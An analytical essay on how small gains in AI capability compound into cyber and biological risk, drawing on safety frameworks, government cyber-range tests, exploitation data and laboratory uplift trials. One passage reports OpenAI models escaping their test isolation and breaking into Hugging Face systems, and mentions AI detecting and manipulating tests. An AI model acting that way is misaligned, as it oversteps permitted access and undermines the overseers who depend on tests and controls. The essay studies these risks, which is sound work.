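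In early August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed on September 1 that the model met the threshold. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger protections against harmful use (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

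A fixed threshold makes sense if most of the harm becomes possible at one level of ability, as Fogelson and colleagues suggest for some dangers. One example is the attack that becomes profitable at 91.2% reliability. But attackers differ in their costs and skills, so their combined harm may rise fairly smoothly as ability improves. A developer's duties would then jump at the threshold without a matching jump in danger. OpenAI's framework also has no level above Critical for later gains in cyber ability to trigger. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was already rewriting the framework.

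Murray and colleagues object in their methodology paper that such thresholds measure only a source of risk. US aviation rules, by contrast, limit catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. Some capability thresholds are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes a developer for setting its threshold at "material uplift" without giving a number, which lets the developer decide afterward whether a result counts.

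Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. That developer compares its model with other publicly available tools. If each of five successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by 30% over the previous one, no single model may look alarming, but together they raise it 3.7-fold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) avoids this problem in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons by suggesting a comparison with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

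### When cheap models cross the threshold

A developer's safeguards cover only its own models. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year at the 50-step project with the newer model, and the developer's safeguards block 95% of them. Successes fall from about 15 a year to less than one. If a cheap model without safeguards then reaches the same reliability, attackers can switch to it and succeed about 15 times a year again.

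Fogelson and colleagues expect cheap models to eventually cross any fixed danger threshold, just as frugal developers catch up on any test with a ceiling. In their account, restricting a rival's access to chips delays the crossing but doesn't prevent it. The small gain that matters most may therefore be the one that takes a cheap model past the threshold, months after the best models passed it. The value of the delay depends on how people use the time.

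Anthropic changed its policy partly for this reason. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that if careful companies paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This describes the problem reasonably, but any developer could use the same argument to justify going ahead.

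### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models, and compounding also helps them. In the 50-step project, a defense that lowers the attacker's reliability from 92% back to 90% per step removes two-thirds of the successes, as would one extra barrier that stops two-thirds of the attacks. If defenders stop only half of the attacks, the upgrade still raises the number of successes by 50%. Murray and colleagues' estimates of how often attacks succeed assume that defenses don't improve, so they may overstate the harm.

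Finding a flaw helps an attacker immediately, but it helps a defender only after someone has fixed the flaw and users have installed the fix. If AI doubles the number of flaws defenders find but they can't fix any more per month than before, the extra flaws only add to the backlog. Fogelson and colleagues note that one model may be slightly better at finding flaws and another at repairing them, so a single score for "cyber ability" can't show which side gains.

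OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that we are in a "defender's window", a short period when defenders can have an advantage before attackers everywhere get similar tools. It proposes giving defenders advanced AI while dealing with older problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells these models, but the order of access matters, since defenders who get a model a few months early can fix flaws before most attackers can look for them.

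### Harm from the AI's own errors and misconduct

AI can also do damage when nobody intends it to. Fogelson and colleagues write the expected harm as

H = ε × rᵗ,

where ε is the share of cases in which a model misbehaves, *t* is time in years, and *r* is the factor by which the harm from one such case grows each year. Harm per case grows because more capable models can do more damage. If ε halves every year and *r* is 1.5, expected harm per action falls by a quarter a year. If *r* is above 2, it rises.

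Total harm also scales with the number of actions. If AI takes three times as many actions as the year before, while ε halves and *r* is 1.5, total harm rises by a factor of 3 × 0.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. A developer could then truthfully report that its models misbehave half as often per action as last year, even though the total harm they cause has more than doubled.

Better AI can lead people to take more risks with it. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 of the 50-step jobs from the running example with the older model, which gets 98% of steps right. About 636 of the jobs contain a mistake, and a checker who catches 90% of them lets 64 through. The firm then buys the newer model, which gets 99% of steps right, and stops checking because it considers that good enough. Now 395 faulty jobs reach clients, about six times as many as before.

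Misconduct is harder to estimate than ordinary mistakes. During internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's policy paper explains that the company had reduced the safeguards for the tests, but nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. The rate of misconduct in ordinary use might have given little warning of this. Tests can also mislead, and Anthropic warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating them.

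Anthropic's threshold for this kind of danger depends partly on how people use the AI. The threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to act on their own and deceive. A company could therefore cross it without any capability gain, by giving its existing model access to more of its systems.

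## What tests in cybersecurity and biology show

Retries help an attacker most when failures waste little time and material, and a failed hacking attempt wastes far less of both than a failed biology experiment. A hacker can often try again within hours and see at once whether an attempt worked. Someone in a laboratory may wait days or weeks for a result, uses up materials each time, and needs hands-on skill.

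Two recent tests give a rough idea of the gap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run through a simulated company network took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. In a 2025 biology trial, 153 novices spent about 22,600 hours in a laboratory and nine completed the main sequence of tasks, which works out to about 2,500 hours per success. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because AI did the hacking alone while people did the laboratory work, half of them without any AI.

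### Simulated attacks with many stages

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated networks for models to attack. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this. A model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

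In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described the first model to complete all 32 steps. The table's figures for later models come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI. The last column uses the average number of steps each model reached to calculate how often it would finish if every step were equally hard and a run ended at its first failure.

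| Model | Average steps reached | Full completions | Completions if all steps were equally hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| Leading US models, July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 80% |

Between the April version of Mythos Preview and the leading models of July, the average number of steps reached rose by 30%, while completions roughly doubled. Compounding would lead us to expect this. If all steps were equally hard, the success rate per step would have had to rise only from 97.6% to 99.3%.

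However, every model completed the attack less often than the last column implies. With about ten attempts per model, any one of these gaps could be due to chance, but they are all in the same direction. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* attributes this to the later steps, which take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that gets halfway through the list has done less than half of the work.

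AISI doesn't give success rates for each of the 32 steps, but it does test models on separate hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, but completed The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six and completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. So the models could still improve on the whole attack when they had almost no room left to improve on single tasks.

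If an attack were just a string of such tasks, a model that almost always completes an eight-hour task would complete a 20-hour attack most of the time. The full attack evidently requires something that the separate tasks don't, and Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes what this may be. Models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, follow a branching plan, or recover from their own errors. Tests of single skills are therefore a poor guide to how close a model is to carrying out a whole attack, and a small improvement in recovering from errors could matter more than another point on those tests.

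### What a larger computing budget adds

How much computing a model can use also affects the results. AISI limits each separate task to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the limit for The Last Ones, so that it can compare new models with old ones. In February 2026, it estimated that under this limit, models' time horizon, the length of hacking task they complete 80% of the time, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat the 4.7-month trend. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5, for example, solved its one remaining long task on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

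On The Last Ones, models were still making progress when they reached 100 million tokens. AISI found that recent models benefit the most from a larger token budget. That makes capability and computing complements, so an attacker with more money gains more from the same model improvement. A test with a small token budget will understate how much the difference between two models matters to such an attacker.

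Money is not much of an obstacle at current prices. In another project, AISI had a model look for weaknesses in a shared computing system. For less than £150 in tokens, the model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other people's data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

### From no successes to twelve out of twelve

AISI has since built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and the designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12.

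Compounding alone can't turn a small gain into a jump of this size. Suppose the true success rates were 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 95% for GPT-6 Astra. Halving GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes would raise its rate only to 22%. Reaching 95% would take 58 times fewer mistakes, however many steps the attack has. Either GPT-6 Astra is far better at most of what this network required, or GPT-5.6 Sol kept getting stuck at one point that GPT-6 Astra can get past. AISI saw something like the second case in April, when Mythos Preview failed on a simulated industrial network because it got stuck in the ordinary office part. The newer version completed that network in 3 of 10 attempts.

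The result overstates what an ordinary user could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had switched off the safeguards that block hacking requests in the public version, nobody was defending the network, and Thesis9 reports that an error in the setup gave the model a head start. The Last Ones also doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. A real attacker whose failed attempt sets off an alarm may lose access, so retries would help less than they do in these tests.

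Open models are behind closed ones, but the delay is short. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, completed The Last Ones about three and a half months after the first closed model did. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. If each attempt cost an attacker $50 and had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, each success would cost $500 on average.

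### Moonshot's two models

Moonshot released K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, in October. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On another in-house test, of long programming jobs, the score rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The odds of success rose about 8.5-fold on the hacking test and 1.2-fold on the programming test, so a prediction based on the programming score would have greatly underestimated the gain in hacking ability.

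This doesn't show that a little more programming skill produces a lot more hacking skill. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work, and some of that training may have taught hacking skills that the programming test doesn't measure. The two tests may also have different mixes of easy and hard tasks. If many of the hacking tasks were just beyond K3, a modest improvement would have been enough to solve most of them.

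Moonshot had tried to limit the increase by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data and practice environments, while keeping general programming. A version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the hacking tasks. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

The cuts would have more effect on an attack that must exploit several flaws in a row. If an attack requires three and successes are independent, the chance of success is 4% with K3, 53% with K3.1 Pro and 74% with the version trained without the cuts. Even with the cuts, K3.1 Pro is about 14 times as likely to succeed as K3. This is probably partly because K3.1 Pro was built from K3 and kept its existing capabilities. Much of hacking is also ordinary programming, a skill Moonshot wanted to preserve.

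AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim, which was not to release an open model that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot achieved this on its own test, where cutting K3.1 Pro's hacking ability moved it from above DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%, to below it. The cuts do little to stop attackers, who can already use DeepSeek's model. Outside developers could also try to train the missing skills back into K3.1 Pro, because it is an open model.

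### What has happened outside the tests

The clearest change so far is in the number of software flaws people find, although one might expect a similar rise in successful attacks if hacking ability has risen this quickly. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the main public catalog of these flaws passed 100,000 new entries for 2026 in November. That is more than twice the total for 2025.

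The number of flaws that attackers are newly known to exploit has grown much more slowly than the number of flaws recorded. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, identifies 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have exploited in the first half of 2026. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of newly recorded flaws rose by 45%. The exploited flaws were equal to 1.4% of the number newly recorded, down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, also by VulnCheck, puts the share at 1.9% in the first half of 2025.

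A lower share can still mean more exploited flaws. If 1.4% holds for all 100,000 entries, attackers will have exploited 1,400 flaws, compared with 950 for 1.9% of 50,000.

The 10% rise suggests that a shortage of known flaws wasn't holding attackers back in early 2026. VulnCheck could attribute 1,061 flaws to discovery with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, so these flaws seem no more attractive than the rest. Attackers exploited about 200 new flaws within a month of publication, almost the same number as in the first halves of the previous two years. VulnCheck concludes that the impact of AI has been "real but modest".

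That conclusion may be out of date, because the data end in June, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and evidence of exploitation often appears months after a flaw becomes public. A narrower count by Google points to a faster rise. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, about two-thirds more per month than in 2025, when there were 127 in the whole year.

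The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also changed its assessment during November. At the start of the month, officials saw far more flaws but no matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the rise largely to hacking software that anyone can get, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

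None of the weaknesses in these attacks were new, and the agency thought the tools gave attackers no abilities that a typical attacker lacked before. But the speed, scale and cost of the attacks changed. VulnCheck counts a flaw once whether attackers use it against ten organizations or ten thousand, so its count can't show these changes. In terms of the expected-harm formula, AI seems so far to have raised the number of attempts more than it has made new kinds of attack possible.

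### Why patching limits defenders

When developers fix more flaws, every organization that uses their software has more fixes to test and install. The NCSC's chief executive said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the project behind the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

Publishing a fix also helps attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program reveals where the flaw was. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to automate this comparison, since it can be easier than finding an unknown flaw. According to VulnCheck, the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

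Suppose an organization takes 100 days to install each repair. If the median time attackers take to exploit a flaw falls from 120 days to 80, the organization goes from being in time for more than half of the exploited flaws to being in time for less than half, even though it works as fast as before. A moderate gain in attackers' speed can therefore do a lot of damage to organizations that were barely keeping up.

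In May, Anthropic said that Claude had found 23,019 possible flaws in other people's software. When VulnCheck published its report, it counted only 126 of them in the public catalog, one of which attackers had exploited. VulnCheck treats the gap as a sign of hype. It could also mean that maintainers can't confirm and fix flaws as fast as a model finds them, or that Anthropic is holding back details until they do. More than 150 findings were still unpublished after the deadline in Anthropic's own disclosure policy.

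### Biological plans on paper

Early studies of biological risk tested whether AI helps people write better plans. In January 2024, RAND, a US research institute, compared small teams that planned a hypothetical attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts rated how workable the plans were, and RAND found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The same month, OpenAI published a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, who did written tasks with or without GPT-4. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

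The measured benefit of AI on planning and computer-based tasks became much larger as models improved. In a small planning trial that Anthropic ran in 2025, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) describes a broader study with eight sets of computer-based tasks, on which novices could spend up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts with only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed the comparison.

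The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices again failed to get everything the models could offer. But none of these studies required hands-on laboratory work.

### Novices in a laboratory

Until 2026, published trials of hands-on laboratory work were short or had at most ten participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks similar to those involved in making a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had no instructor and could try each task as often as they liked. The models were the best available from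 three leading developers, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to succeed. They both overestimated the AI and underestimated how hard the work was.

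The trial had too few successes to reliably detect even a large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only 36% of the time. The result is good evidence against the sixfold or tenfold increases that people sometimes fear, but it can't rule out a doubling.

Partial progress shows the AI's effect more clearly. On a basic task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 stages, and the AI group had a higher completion rate in 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They planned the pooled analysis only after the trial, so it deserves less weight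 than the main result.

If three tasks each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, and their outcomes were independent, people would be 2.9 times as likely to complete all three. The pooled model's estimate for the three core tasks together is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. These intervals are too wide to rule out compounding, but the details of the trial suggest why there may have been little of it. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 stages. The exception was the last stage of a core task that involved assembling DNA, on which the models often gave wrong answers. That stage could be a bottleneck, because a participant who got further on everything else could still fail there.

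### Whether better plans led to better results

No published study has scored people's written plans and then tested the same people in the laboratory. Across studies, the advantage from AI is about fourfold on computer-based tasks and probably less than threefold on laboratory tasks. The size of this gap is uncertain because the studies differ in their tasks, measures and participants.

The most direct evidence comes from the DNA task in the laboratory trial, where participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Novices are poorly equipped to notice such mistakes because recognizing a wrong answer takes some knowledge of biology. In software, however, a wrong answer often produces an error message within seconds, which the model can use to correct itself.

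Other problems, such as learning to handle cells, had little to do with planning. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because cell handling is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group came to see AI as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

It is hard to tell from this how much a better model would help. Newer models may make fewer mistakes on the DNA task, and Hong and colleagues point to specialized tools that already do. If that task was the main obstacle, a modest improvement on it could raise the number of people who complete all three tasks far more than the improvements on the other two did. If the main obstacle is bench skill, a better text-based model would add little until people also get better demonstrations or machines that do the handling.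 The trial also gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory and left out obtaining the materials, so it didn't measure how much AI would help someone equip a laboratory or get the materials.
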